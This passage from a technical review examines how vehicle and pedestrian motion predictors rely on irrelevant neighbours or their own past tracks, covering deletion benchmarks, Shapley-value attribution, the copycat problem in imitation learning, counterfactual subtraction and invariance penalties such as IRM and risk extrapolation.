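The last explanation is that deleting road users can change which manoeuvres a predictor includes among its six paths. Many predictors learn from the data which manoeuvres to include, and nothing guarantees that the six paths will cover all the plausible ones. A model may use several paths for driving straight on at different speeds and none for a right turn. If deleting some parked cars makes the model drop the right turn, and the car did turn right, minADE rises sharply. Roelofs and colleagues traced some of the largest failures to such omissions. In one scene, though, Scene Transformer originally left out the path straight ahead, possibly because of an irrelevant vehicle in front, and included it after the deletion.

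These explanations call for different remedies. Penalising the influence of irrelevant neighbours might help if a model uses them in place of the map or has memorised coincidences involving them. It would not supply a missing manoeuvre if the problem is how the model picks its paths. If the problem is that the training data contains too few empty streets, adding emptier scenes may be enough, without any causal reasoning.

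### Training with fewer neighbours

Roelofs and colleagues tried that last remedy in two forms, the simpler of which needs no labels. While training the all-agents version of MultiPath++, they deleted each static agent with a probability of 10 per cent, except those whose paths the model had to predict. The per-scene change under the non-causal deletion test fell from 0.226 to 0.183 metres. Accuracy on unaltered scenes also improved, with minADE falling from 0.900 to 0.819.

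Deleting agents at the same rate whether or not they were moving also made the model steadier, but raised its minADE to 0.948, probably because moving agents are more often causal. If training removes the car that the target brakes for but keeps the braking in the recorded path, the network learns to predict braking without a cause.

The other form used the human labels. The researchers moved about 30,000 labelled scenes from the validation set into the training data, added copies from which they had randomly deleted non-causal agents, and tested on the remaining labelled scenes. They also trained a comparison model with the same extra scenes but without the deletions.

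| MultiPath++ training | minADE, full scene | Per-scene change (S) | S as share of original error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agents, ordinary | 0.900 m | 0.226 m | 25.1% |
| All agents, dropping any neighbour | 0.948 m | 0.209 m | 22.0% |
| All agents, dropping static neighbours | 0.819 m | 0.183 m | 22.3% |
| Recording car only, extra scenes | 0.395 m | 0.150 m | 38.0% |
| Recording car only, extra scenes, dropping non-causal agents | 0.373 m | 0.138 m | 37.0% |

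The labels helped only a little. The per-scene change fell by 8 per cent, but most of that reduction accompanied a general gain in accuracy, since the relative figure hardly moved. The simple rule about static agents achieved more, although the two experiments used different versions of the model and the labels covered only the added scenes. The result is still discouraging for a developer, because five people had to watch every scene to label it.

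More training data also made MultiPath++ less sensitive to deletions. With all of Waymo's training set instead of a tenth of it, the relative change fell from 37.0 to 25.1 per cent and minADE fell from 1.222 to 0.900. The returns diminished, as half the data already brought the relative change down to 28.0 per cent. The effect of the last fifth of the data depends on the measure. It reduced the per-scene change slightly, from 0.236 to 0.226 metres, but raised the average error after deletion from 0.925 to 0.945 metres.

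### Is a changed forecast a mistake?

The benchmark assumes that an agent with no influence on the driver should have no influence on the forecast. But such an agent can still provide information, as in the red-light example. Although the models here received the states of traffic signals, other common causes remain hidden. If a car two lanes away swerves around debris that the sensors missed, a good predictor should take the swerve into account, even if the recording car's driver never looked at that car.

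The labels also leave out indirect influence. Roelofs and colleagues give the example of a queue of five cars ahead of the recording car, in which the first car's braking eventually makes the cars behind it brake too. They expected labellers to mark only the car directly in front of the recording car. The test then deletes the other four, which would have given a careful human driver early warning. A model that had learned to use the front car's behaviour would do worse after the deletion, and the benchmark would count this as a weakness. Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023) dispute the benchmark partly on these grounds in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*. They also object that people judged agents one at a time, whereas the test deletes them in groups.

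Another mismatch is that the labellers judged what would influence a human driver, but Waymo's *Motion* documentation describes the recordings as a mixture of manual and autonomous driving, with no labels to distinguish the two. In some scenes, therefore, the path to be predicted came from software that may have reacted to different things.

Counting improvements as instability is more defensible as a test of whether irrelevant agents affect a forecast than as an estimate of danger. If a forecast improves when those agents are deleted, they were distorting the original forecast, which the benchmark is meant to detect. As an estimate of danger, the measure is less suitable because it gives the same weight to predicting a turn that was previously missed as to missing a turn that was previously predicted. It also includes small shifts in either direction that would make no difference to a planner.

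Deleting road users can leave a scene incoherent as well as empty. Suppose a cyclist ahead of the recording car swings out around a parked van. If the cyclist matters to the recording car but the van does not, the test removes only the van, and the cyclist then swerves around an empty space. A strange forecast for such a scene is weak evidence about how the model behaves on real streets.

None of this measures transfer to a new city, and Roelofs and colleagues distinguish their test from harder shifts such as new locations or weather. They argue that failures so close to the training data are in some ways more urgent. That is a reasonable engineering priority, but the deletion test doesn't show whether a model that passes it will also cope better somewhere unfamiliar.

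Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *ControlledShifts*. They trained four predictors on about 45,000 Waymo scenes, split in different ways. For one test, they held out the 15 per cent of scenes with the most non-causal agents and deleted those agents. For another, they held out scenes with unusual road layouts, mostly long, straight corridors. They also trained a small network that receives only the target's own past. The table gives the change in minFDE between familiar and held-out scenes.

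| Model | Parameters | Crowded scenes, non-causal agents deleted | Unusual road layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's past only | 0.6 million | +12.3% | −4.6% |
| AutoBot | 1.5 million | +27.4% | +36.6% |
| Scene Transformer | 7.6 million | +23.2% | +17.5% |
| Wayformer | 15.1 million | +21.3% | +8.0% |
| MTR | 27.2 million | +21.3% | +7.6% |

The network that takes no neighbours as input performs worse on the crowded scenes, although deleting neighbours cannot affect it. Those scenes must be inherently harder, so the deletion accounts for only part of the other models' drop in performance. Roelofs and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each scene with its own altered copy.

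The four full predictors rank in the same order on both tests, which is also their order of size. Ignoring irrelevant neighbours and coping with new roads may go together, or larger models may be better at both for unrelated reasons. Navarro and colleagues trained each model only once per test, and the gap between Wayformer and MTR is tiny. Both tests use recordings from the same cities, and the researchers leave transfer between places for future work.

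## How much models lean on the target's own past

Deleting neighbours shows how sensitive a forecast is to them, but not how much they contribute compared with the target's own past motion. Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues measured both contributions in *You Mostly Walk Alone* (2021). On three standard datasets, including nuScenes, the past accounted for nearly all of the accuracy they could attribute, and the neighbours for almost none. This raises doubts about the need for counterfactual subtraction, a causal method meant to make models depend more on the past.

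### Dividing the credit

The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed the values that bear his name in 1953, as a fair way to divide a payout among players who earned it together. Here the players are a model's inputs and the payout is accuracy. An input's Shapley value is the improvement from adding it to the inputs already present, averaged over every order in which one could add them:

φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

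N is the set of all n inputs, S is a subset without input i, and v(S) is the model's score when it has only the inputs in S. In an invented example where v is minus the error, a forecast for a car is off by 12 metres with neither the car's past nor its one neighbour, 2 metres with the past alone, 11 with the neighbour alone and 1.5 with both. Adding the past reduces the error by 10 metres without the neighbour and by 9.5 with it, so the past's credit is the average, 9.75 metres. The neighbour's credit is (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75 metres. The two values add up to the total improvement of 10.5 metres.

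The result depends on how the inputs are removed. Makansi and colleagues removed a neighbour by cutting its link to the target inside the network, and replaced the target's past with a stationary track. This replacement removes the target's current speed as well as its earlier movements. A car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 30 metres in three seconds, and a model given a stationary track would miss most of that distance. A high value for the past is therefore almost inevitable, and the values for the neighbours are more informative.

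The number of neighbours varies between scenes, so Makansi and colleagues took the highest value among the neighbours in each scene and averaged these maximums over the dataset. They call the result the social interaction score. It is near zero if even the most helpful neighbour contributes nothing, but it cannot be used to detect neighbours that make a forecast worse.

### Real neighbours and random ones

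They tested three published models, Social-STGCNN, PECNet and Trajectron++, and their own variant, Trajectron++Edge. The variant has a deeper encoder for past motion and a separate link to each neighbour, whereas Trajectron++ pools all neighbours of the same type. They used the ETH-UCY and nuScenes datasets and the Stanford Drone Dataset, which shows pedestrians, cyclists and cars on a university campus. They added SportVU, which tracks professional basketball players, because they expected interactions to matter more in basketball.

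On the first three datasets, the social interaction score was close to zero. As a check, the researchers inserted a random agent from another scene or moment, which should not affect the target. It contributed almost exactly as much as the real neighbours, even though the score counts only the neighbour that contributes most. In the 2022 conference version, Makansi and colleagues add that a random agent could still matter if it is placed in a pedestrian's path, and suggest keeping it at a distance.

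They also compared average errors with and without all the neighbours. Units differ between datasets, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| Dataset | Model | minADE, with → without neighbours | minFDE, with → without neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETH-UCY | Social-STGCNN | 0.45 → 0.45 | 0.76 → 0.76 |
| ETH-UCY | Trajectron++ | 0.30 → 0.31 | 0.51 → 0.52 |
| Stanford Drone | PECNet | 9.29 → 9.28 | 15.93 → 15.93 |
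| nuScenes | Trajectron++ | 0.49 → 0.49 | 0.77 → 0.77 |
| nuScenes | Trajectron++Edge | 0.26 → 0.26 | 0.43 → 0.44 |
| SportVU | PECNet | 7.95 → 9.78 | 17.38 → 17.38 |
| SportVU | Trajectron++ | 4.86 → 6.62 | 5.31 → 8.98 |
| SportVU | Trajectron++Edge | 4.78 → 7.49 | 5.22 → 11.18 |

The variant nearly halved the error on nuScenes. Its deeper encoder for past motion is a more likely reason than its use of neighbours, since the variant does just as well without them.

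In basketball, by contrast, removing the other players and the ball raised minADE by 36 per cent for Trajectron++ and by 57 per cent for the variant, and real players contributed far more than random ones. In one counter-attack, three players and the ball mattered more than the target's own past. The same designs can therefore learn interactions when doing so improves prediction. In street recordings, most people and cars keep doing what they were doing, and interactions are brief and rare.

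A low score for neighbours on street data does not prove that a model is at fault. Makansi and colleagues point out that a score near zero reveals a failure only if the neighbour is known to have influenced the target. Even a perfect model might get a low average score over thousands of uneventful scenes. The analysis also does not score the map's contribution, so it does not show whether a model relies on past motion at the expense of the road layout.

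The deletion tests on Waymo's data seem to contradict these results, since removing irrelevant agents there changed the error in each scene by a quarter or more. This is partly because increases and decreases in error cancel in an average. But they would not cancel in the social interaction score, which would detect a neighbour that helped in some scenes even if others made predictions worse elsewhere. The older models probably also made less use of neighbours, or had less opportunity to learn from them on much smaller datasets.

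### Policies that repeat themselves

Relying on the past is considered a bigger problem in imitation learning, which trains a policy (a network that chooses actions) to copy an expert's recorded actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a driving network whose input images show the dashboard as well as the road. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network learns to brake when the light is on, treating an effect of braking as its cause. It does well on the recordings but fails on the road, where the light stays off until the network itself brakes.

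Past motion can act like the dashboard light because it reveals the previous action. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, in which otherwise identical networks learned to drive with or without the car's past positions. The network with history predicted the expert's actions better in held-out recordings, but when driving, it covered about half the distance of the network without history and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4. The spread in collision counts was almost as large as the averages, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

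Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, named this the copycat problem. Suppose a driver waits five seconds at a red light and then drives for five, making ten decisions a second. A policy that always repeats the driver's previous action gets only one of the hundred decisions wrong, but on the road it would never start moving. They argue that the problem arises when successive actions correlate strongly and the policy can recover the previous action from its input.

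They tested this on six simulated robots, not on cars. For each policy, they trained a small network to predict the policy's next action from its previous nine. In all six tasks the imitator's actions were more predictable than the expert's, and the larger the gap, the worse the imitator tended to perform.

Their remedy is a penalty on past information. A second network, the adversary, tries to recover the previous action a_{t−1} from the policy's internal features e_t, and the policy learns to prevent this. But erasing everything about the previous action would also erase information needed to choose the next one, a_t. The adversary therefore receives a_t as well, and training pushes up its remaining uncertainty:

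H(a_{t−1} | e_t, a_t)

Information that the two actions share no longer helps the adversary, so the policy can keep it.

A simpler fix, used to train the 2018 driving policy ChauffeurNet, is to hide the car's past motion in half of the training examples. But removing one shortcut can lead a policy to use another. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a study of drone flight, the policy had been copying the last velocity command, and when that was withheld, it relied on the measured velocity instead. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists several fixes for this family of failures and notes that nobody has shown any of them to work on a different instance.

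### What carries over to other vehicles

Prediction models can rely on the same correlation, since extrapolating past motion also keeps the average error low. Extrapolation fails when a waiting car sets off or a driver begins to turn, which is when the forecast matters most for planning.

Motion prediction mostly lacks the feedback that affects copycat driving policies. When a copycat policy brakes, it creates a stationary past that leads it to brake again. A predictor does not move the target, so if it forecasts that a waiting car will stay put and the car sets off, the new movement soon appears in the track and the forecast can recover. The mistake may still be dangerous. Predictors that build a path step by step from their own output are a partial exception, because an early error becomes input for later steps.

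Researchers disagree about what causes the failures in imitation learning. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* mentions earlier work that rejects causal confusion as an explanation and attributes the failures to feedback, which takes a policy into situations the demonstrations did not cover. If that is right, most of the copycat evidence has little bearing on prediction. If causal confusion alone can cause the failures, a predictor could also fail this way in a new city. The Grand Theft Auto experiment does not settle which explanation is correct. Access to history improved the network's results on held-out recordings, the closest equivalent to an ordinary prediction benchmark, and worsened them only when the network drove.

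The target's past is also more useful to a predictor than a car's own past is to its planner, because only the planner has a route to follow. *Self-supervised Pretraining for Integrated Prediction and Planning of Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes a system built around this difference, with the full past tracks of other agents as input but only the current state of the self-driving car, to prevent copying. *HiMAP* (2026), a predictor designed to work without reliable tracking, performed poorly on Argoverse 2 when it had only the target's current state and the map, and improved greatly when it could reconstruct past motion. Hiding the past altogether to stop a predictor from extrapolating would therefore make its predictions much less accurate.

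### Subtracting an imagined past

*Human Trajectory Prediction via Counterfactual Analysis* starts from the opposite worry, that models learn too much from the surroundings. If the training data contain many left turns at crossroads, a network may forecast a left turn at any crossroads, whatever the pedestrian has been doing. With F as the predictor, the subtraction described earlier is:

Ŷ_causal = F(X, E) − F(x′, E)

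The model makes one forecast from the target's past, X, and its surroundings, E, and a second with X replaced by an imagined past, x′. The researchers treat the second forecast as the bias of the environment, since it doesn't use the real past. They subtract it from the first, and training minimises the squared distance between the result and the true path. Unlike an invariance penalty, the method doesn't compare places, so it needs no record of where each example came from.

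They set x′ to zeros, to the mean over all pedestrians, or to random values. They describe zeros as steady motion in a straight line, which is reasonable for a track expressed as relative speeds. But in their experiments they replaced the network's encoded features, where a row of zeros need not correspond to any motion.

They added the subtraction to three existing models. The table gives ADE and FDE for the version with zeros, in metres for ETH-UCY and pixels for the Stanford Drone Dataset.

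| Model and dataset | Published result | Researchers' own rerun | With subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| STGAT, ETH-UCY | 0.43 / 0.83 | 0.47 / 0.93 | 0.40 / 0.77 |
| Social-STGCNN, ETH-UCY | 0.44 / 0.75 | 0.45 / 0.75 | 0.43 / 0.66 |
| PECNet, Stanford Drone | 9.96 / 15.88 | 10.27 / 15.99 | 9.19 / 15.31 |

The rerun is the fairer comparison because it uses the same settings as the modified model, but all three reruns were weaker than the published results. STGAT's gain in ADE is less than half as large when measured against the published figure instead of the rerun. With the mean in place of zeros, STGAT scored 0.44 / 0.84, slightly worse than its published result, and with random values it scored 0.42 / 0.80.

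Each ETH-UCY test uses one of five scenes and leaves it out of training, so the location is new to the model. The researchers illustrate environmental bias with the Univ scene, a crowded square unlike the streets in the training data. On Univ, the modified STGAT beat a rerun of the original model but only matched the published result. The modified Social-STGCNN did worse than its published version, with an ADE of 0.49 compared with 0.44.

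It is also doubtful that the second forecast isolates bias. The features for the surroundings come from all the pedestrians' tracks, including the target's, so E may still contain some of the target's real past. The surroundings also have real effects, as when someone steps aside to avoid a collision. As with *Beyond Patterns*, a network that simply added the contributions of X and E would lose those effects along with the bias.

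If a flexible network does more than add the effects of the track and the surroundings, the bias can survive. The formula guarantees only that the output is zero when the real past equals x′. Let x be 1 for a real track and 0 for the imagined one, and let e be 1 at a crossroads and 0 elsewhere. Suppose the network computes a leftward shift of 3 · x · e metres. At a crossroads, the shift is 3 metres for the real track and zero for the imagined one, so subtracting leaves the full 3 metres and the unwanted bias toward left turns remains.

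Makansi and colleagues tested two of the same models on the same datasets, and their findings raise a further doubt. When they removed every neighbour, the distance errors of Social-STGCNN and PECNet barely changed. The main experiments with subtraction used no images of the scene, so the surroundings consisted only of other pedestrians. If the models hardly used these pedestrians, there was little bias to subtract, and the gains may have come from some other effect of training on a difference. Neighbours did have some influence, since Social-STGCNN's probability estimates got slightly worse without them.

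### Tests on current vehicle predictors

No study since 2025 appears to have repeated the full comparison of the target's past, real neighbours and a random agent on current vehicle predictors. Jost and colleagues calculated Shapley values only for neighbours, whose helpful and harmful influences largely cancelled out. *Frozen LLMs as Map-Aware Spatio-Temporal Reasoners for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (2026) compares predictors given the target's track alone, the track and neighbours, or the track, neighbours and map. The last had the lowest error. This comparison measures how useful the inputs are, not how much a finished model relies on each. *Beyond Patterns* applies counterfactual subtraction to vehicles but does not test it in isolation.

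Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) come closest to a copycat test in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*. They used MTR, a leading predictor on Waymo's data, to drive the self-driving car in simulation. In 3,888 recorded scenes, the car came within two metres of the recorded destination 51 per cent of the time. They then kept each scene's one-second history but added other reachable destinations, such as the end of a left turn, for a total of about 9,096 cases. The success rate fell to 21 per cent.

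That fall may not be due to copying, because MTR is not given the destination. The new test has about 2.3 destinations per scene, so a planner that always took the same path, and could reach only the original destination, would drop from 51 to about 22 per cent. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the unfairness and also report a version that follows whichever of MTR's six paths ends nearest the destination. That version succeeded in 31 per cent of cases, but they give no figure for it on the original scenes, so the effect of copying remains unknown.

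## Penalising cues whose value changes from place to place

Invariance penalties compare a model's performance in different places, whereas counterfactual subtraction works on pooled data. The penalties discourage the model from using cues that are more reliable in some places than in others.

### Two cues in three cities

Suppose a model has two cues for predicting whether a car will turn or go straight on. The arrow painted on the car's lane is correct in 75 per cent of scenes in every city. The movement of a neighbouring car is correct in 90 per cent of scenes in city A, 80 per cent in city B, and only 10 per cent in city C, where the two cars' lanes usually lead in different directions. The table gives the error of a model that relies on one cue alone.

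| Cue | City A | City B | Average of A and B | City C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane arrow | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Neighbour | 10% | 20% | 15% | 90% |

Ordinary training on A and B selects the neighbour cue because its error rate is 15 per cent rather than 25, and the model is then wrong in 90 per cent of scenes in C.

### The same rule in every city

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed a training principle to prevent this. They divide the model into a part Φ that turns the input into features and a part w that turns the features into a forecast. Training looks for the lowest total error, but only among models in which the same w is the best possible choice in every training environment:

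minimise Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ), subject to w minimising R_e(w ∘ Φ) for every e

Here R_e is the average error in environment e. In the example, let +1 stand for a turn and −1 for going straight, with both equally common, and let each cue also be +1 or −1. The forecast with the lowest squared error is the cue times a multiplier, which equals the share of scenes where the cue is right minus the share where it is wrong. For the lane arrow, the multiplier is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 in every city. For the neighbour, it is 0.8 in A and 0.6 in B. No single multiplier for the neighbour is best in both cities, so the constraint excludes that cue.

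Causation matters here because the relation between an outcome and its direct causes should hold when other parts of the system change. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, with random noise at each step. When X₁ and the noise in Y both have a variance of 10, the best forecast of Y from both variables has weights of 0.09 on X₁ and 0.91 on X₂. When both variances are 20, the weights are 0.05 and 0.95. If the forecast uses only X₁, its weight is 1 whatever the variances are.

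However, a stable cue is not necessarily a cause. If a hidden traffic light makes a neighbouring car's braking equally informative in all the training cities, the braking satisfies the constraint as well as a true cause would.

The constraint is also hard to impose on a neural network, because every change to the features requires solving for the best w again in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use an approximation called IRMv1. They treat the whole network as Φ, fix w at 1 as a number that multiplies the output, and add a penalty:

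Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (dR_e(w · Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

The derivative measures how the error in one environment would change if the network scaled up all its forecasts slightly. It is zero when scaling them up or down would not reduce the error. Suppose the network multiplies the neighbour cue by 0.7, as a compromise between A and B. With half the squared error as the loss, the derivative is −0.07 in A, where scaling up would help, and +0.07 in B, where scaling down would help. If the network multiplies the lane arrow by 0.5, the derivative is zero in both environments.

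### Penalising the variance of error

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, proposed a simpler penalty, the variance of the error across the m training environments:

J = (1/m) Σ_e R_e + λ · Var(R_1, …, R_m)

The lane arrow has an error of 0.25 in both cities, so its variance is zero and J is 0.25. The neighbour has errors of 0.10 and 0.20, with a mean of 0.15 and a variance of 0.0025. Training therefore selects the lane only if

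λ > (0.25 − 0.15) / 0.0025 = 40

Krueger and colleagues add up the errors instead of averaging them, which doubles the threshold to 80. Either way, the penalty increases the model's error in both training cities but reduces it in C.

The threshold rises steeply as the training cities become more alike. If the neighbour were wrong in 14 per cent of scenes in A and 16 per cent in B, its average error would still be 15 per cent, but λ would have to exceed 1,000. If the neighbour were equally reliable in both, the penalty would be zero for any λ. *Risk Variance Penalization* (Xie, Ye and colleagues, 2020) uses the square root of the variance instead, which lowers the first two thresholds to 2 and 10, but a cue that is equally reliable in both cities still incurs no penalty.

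Small samples make the two cues harder to tell apart. If training estimates the variance from batches of 20 scenes per city, chance alone gives the lane arrow an average variance of about 0.0047, compared with 0.0056 for the neighbour. The threshold then rises from 40 to about 107.

The variance penalty also assumes that the environments are about equally difficult. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot distinguish unavoidable noise from a model's failure to learn, so it can make forecasts equally bad everywhere. This could be a serious problem in driving. Cars move faster on a highway than in a car park, so errors in metres will usually be larger on the highway, however good the model. A large λ could then reward the model for becoming less accurate in the car park. The gradient penalty is less affected, because extra noise in the outcome raises the error without changing the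 best forecast.

### Coloured digits

The numbers in the driving example match those of Colored MNIST, an image task that Arjovsky and colleagues designed. The network has to tell handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The researchers flipped a quarter of the labels, so the digit's shape predicts the label correctly 75 per cent of the time. They also coloured each digit red or green, so that colour matches the label in 90 and 80 per cent of cases in the two training environments and 10 per cent in the test. The table gives the two teams' reported accuracies.

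| Training | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Gradient penalty | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Variance penalty | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| Ordinary, on images without colour | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Both penalties recover most of the accuracy the network loses by relying on colour. But Arjovsky and colleagues used the test environment to choose the settings for the gradient penalty, and Krueger and colleagues reused those settings. A developer couldn't choose settings this way for an unknown city, because they would have no data from it.

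Krueger and colleagues also made versions in which the mix of digits or colours differed between the training environments. The variance penalty did better than the gradient penalty on every version. However, when they tried 340 random combinations of settings on strongly unbalanced versions, the variance penalty beat guessing in only 2 to 24 per cent of runs, depending on the version, and the gradient penalty never did.

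### An artificial cue for pedestrians

Liu and colleagues applied the gradient penalty to motion prediction. They describe it as a penalty on variation in error between environments, but their training formula uses the squared gradient. In their main experiment, on the ETH-UCY dataset, the STGAT network took 3.2 seconds of a pedestrian's track as input and predicted the next 4.8 seconds.

They gave the network an extra input at each time step t, meant to represent the level of noise in the recording:

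σ_t = α · (γ_t + 1)

where γ_t is the squared change in the pedestrian's velocity over eight time steps, and α sets the strength of the cue. The recorded positions stayed the same. As the formula is written, γ_t compares the velocity at step t with the velocity eight steps later. The observed track has only eight steps, so the cue reveals part of the answer. Its meaning also changes with α. A change in velocity that produces a reading of 2 at strength 1 produces 16 at strength 8 and 128 at strength 64.

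Liu and colleagues trained the network on four locations, each with a different strength (1, 2, 4 or 8), and tested it on the fifth with strengths from 1 to 64. Up to strength 8, all the methods did about equally well. At 64, the ADE with ordinary training was about 3.0 metres, roughly three times its level in the training range. With counterfactual subtraction it was about 2.5 metres. With the gradient penalty, the ADE barely changed as the strength increased, and it changed less for larger λ.

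This shows that the penalty can make a network rely less on a misleading input even when nobody has identified that input beforehand. However, the test is unusually favourable, because the cue's meaning varies eightfold across the training locations. A model that never received the extra input would have a perfectly flat curve. Unstable cues in real traffic are harder to remove because they are mixed into tracks and maps that the model needs.

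Liu and colleagues trained on unmodified data from four locations and tested on unmodified data from another, outside a hotel. The table gives averages over five runs, in metres, with one predicted path per pedestrian.

| Training | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.536 ± 0.015 | 1.088 ± 0.039 |
| Counterfactual subtraction | 0.512 ± 0.057 | 1.029 ± 0.136 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.457 ± 0.054 | 0.918 ± 0.098 |

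The penalty reduced ADE by 15 per cent compared with ordinary training. This is better evidence than the results with the artificial cue, but it comes from only one of the five possible held-out locations, and the penalty's advantage over counterfactual subtraction is about as large as the variation between runs. The researchers tried values of λ from 0.001 to 100 and do not explain how they chose among them.

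### When the change is real

The penalty did not help when the pedestrians' behaviour itself changed. Liu and colleagues simulated people crossing a circle while keeping a minimum distance from one another. They trained a variant of PECNet on distances of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 metres and tested it on other distances. The table gives ADE in metres.

| Model | Training distances | 0.4 m | 0.6 m | 0.8 m |
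|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.113 | 0.112 | 0.192 | 0.309 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.115 | 0.114 | 0.191 | 0.309 |
| Separate style encoder | 0.063 | 0.070 | 0.112 | 0.242 |
| Style encoder and penalty | 0.065 | 0.069 | 0.107 | 0.221 |

On its own, the penalty made practically no difference at any distance. The distance people keep from one another affects where they will walk, but it varies between environments, so the penalty discourages the network from using it. The separate style encoder reduced the error at 0.6 metres to 0.112. Adding the penalty to the encoder lowered the error slightly at 0.6 metres and by 9 per cent at 0.8 metres.

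The encoder has an advantage partly because it receives one or more long recordings from the same environment, which show the style, whereas the other models receive only the short past track. A car company could supply such recordings only after driving in a new city for a while.

All these results are for pedestrians, real or simulated. Liu and colleagues expected similar benefits for vehicles but left that test to future work.

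### Too few cities

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) studied how many environments the principle needs, using a model of the data in which some features relate to the outcome in the same way everywhere and others do not. If the observed input is a linear mixture of these features, the principle recovers the stable ones only when the training environments outnumber the unstable features. With fewer environments, a model that uses unstable features can satisfy the constraint and have a lower training error than the model that ignores them.

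Unstable cues can compensate for one another. Suppose one cue has a strength of 0.8 in city A and 0.6 in city B, and another has 0.2 in A and 0.4 in B, with equal and independent noise. Their sum has a strength of 1.0 in both cities, so it looks stable. A third training city with strengths of 0.7 and 0.6 would reveal the instability, because the sum there is 1.3.

In the linear setting, Waymo's six cities would allow for at most five unstable features and nuPlan's four cities for at most three, and traffic surely differs between cities in more ways than that. Developers could treat each junction as an environment instead, but each environment would then have fewer scenes and a noisier error estimate. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that environments made by splitting the data at random contain no useful differences, while splitting on an arbitrary variable can create new spurious correlations.

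For non-linear models such as neural networks, Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that even a nearly perfect score on the training objective guarantees little. They constructed a model that uses only stable features on almost all the training data and switches to the ordinary solution elsewhere. The penalty is tiny because the switch affects few training examples. In a sufficiently different environment, nearly every example triggers the switch, and the model fails in the kind of environment the penalty was meant to handle. They extended these results to the variance penalty. The proof does not show that training will find such a model, but it does show that a low penalty on known cities is not enough to certify a predictor for a new one.

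### A penalty of zero for the wrong model

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates a separate fault in the approximation, using two cues like those in the driving example. In its counterexample, the stable cue is right in 90 per cent of cases in every environment. The unstable cue is right in 80 per cent of cases in the first training environment, 75 per cent in the second and 10 per cent in the test environment. The table gives half the mean squared error.

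| Training | First environment | Second environment | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full invariance principle | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Gradient approximation, very large λ | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

All three models choose the same answer every time, since the stable cue always outweighs the other, but they differ in confidence. The model from the gradient approximation outputs 0.96 when the cues agree and 0.29 when they disagree, so it depends on the unstable cue more than the ordinary model does. That error would affect a planner that weighs possible manoeuvres by their probabilities.

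The gradient penalty misses the problem because it measures only whether scaling all the forecasts together would help. Here, overconfident forecasts in some cases balance underconfident ones in others, no matter how reliable the unstable cue is. Adding more training environments like the first two therefore does not help. The outcome would change only if the unstable cue were, on average, about as accurate as guessing.

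The variance penalty avoids this problem. With the same numbers and a large λ, the best model uses only the stable cue, because that model's error is 0.18 in both training environments. The variance penalty is not better in general, though, because it has its own weakness when environments differ in difficulty.

Kamath and colleagues also trained networks on a version of Colored MNIST with these reliabilities. The gradient penalty did about as well as ordinary training, although the theory predicts that it would do worse for a perfectly trained model. Its failure became clearer when they used a network that processed shape and colour separately. Using separate encoders for the map and the traffic, as recommended earlier, therefore does not protect against this fault.

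But they also found that, for this simple kind of data, any two different environments are enough for the full principle to identify the stable cue. This is consistent with the result of Rosenfeld and colleagues, because the data have only one unstable cue.

### Well-tuned ordinary training

The theory leaves open whether the penalties help in practice. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a test suite of seven image datasets, each divided into environments. The paper compared ordinary training with eight other methods, including the gradient penalty, and gave each the same number of random trials to find good settings. Across 45,900 trained networks, no method beat the average accuracy of ordinary training by more than one percentage point. Krueger and colleagues later tested the variance penalty on four of the datasets.

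| Training | Colored MNIST | VLCS | PACS | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.0% | 77.4% | 85.7% | 67.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 51.8% | 78.1% | 84.4% | 66.6% |
| Variance penalty | 52.1% | 77.9% | 85.8% | 66.7% |

VLCS, PACS and Office-Home contain photographs or drawings of objects from several sources. The Colored MNIST result is more surprising, because the gradient penalty had done so well there. DomainBed averages over three choices of test environment, so its figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. For these results, it also chose settings differently, selecting models on held-out data from the training environments.

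In the driving example, every λ below 40 gives an error of 15 per cent on held-out scenes from A and B, and every λ above 40 gives 25 per cent, so a developer would choose a value that leaves the neighbour cue in place. Holding out a whole city is a better test, but holding out B leaves only A, and the variance of a single error is zero. The developer would need at least three training cities, one of which would have to resemble C in how well the neighbour cue works. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete.

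### How far the replies go

One reply is that DomainBed mostly tests a different problem. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves note that, outside Colored MNIST, changing the environment changes how the images look but probably not which label is correct. For example, a photograph and a drawing of a dog are both labelled "dog". An invariance penalty then has little to correct, and Arjovsky and colleagues had already expected ordinary training to do well when people label images consistently.

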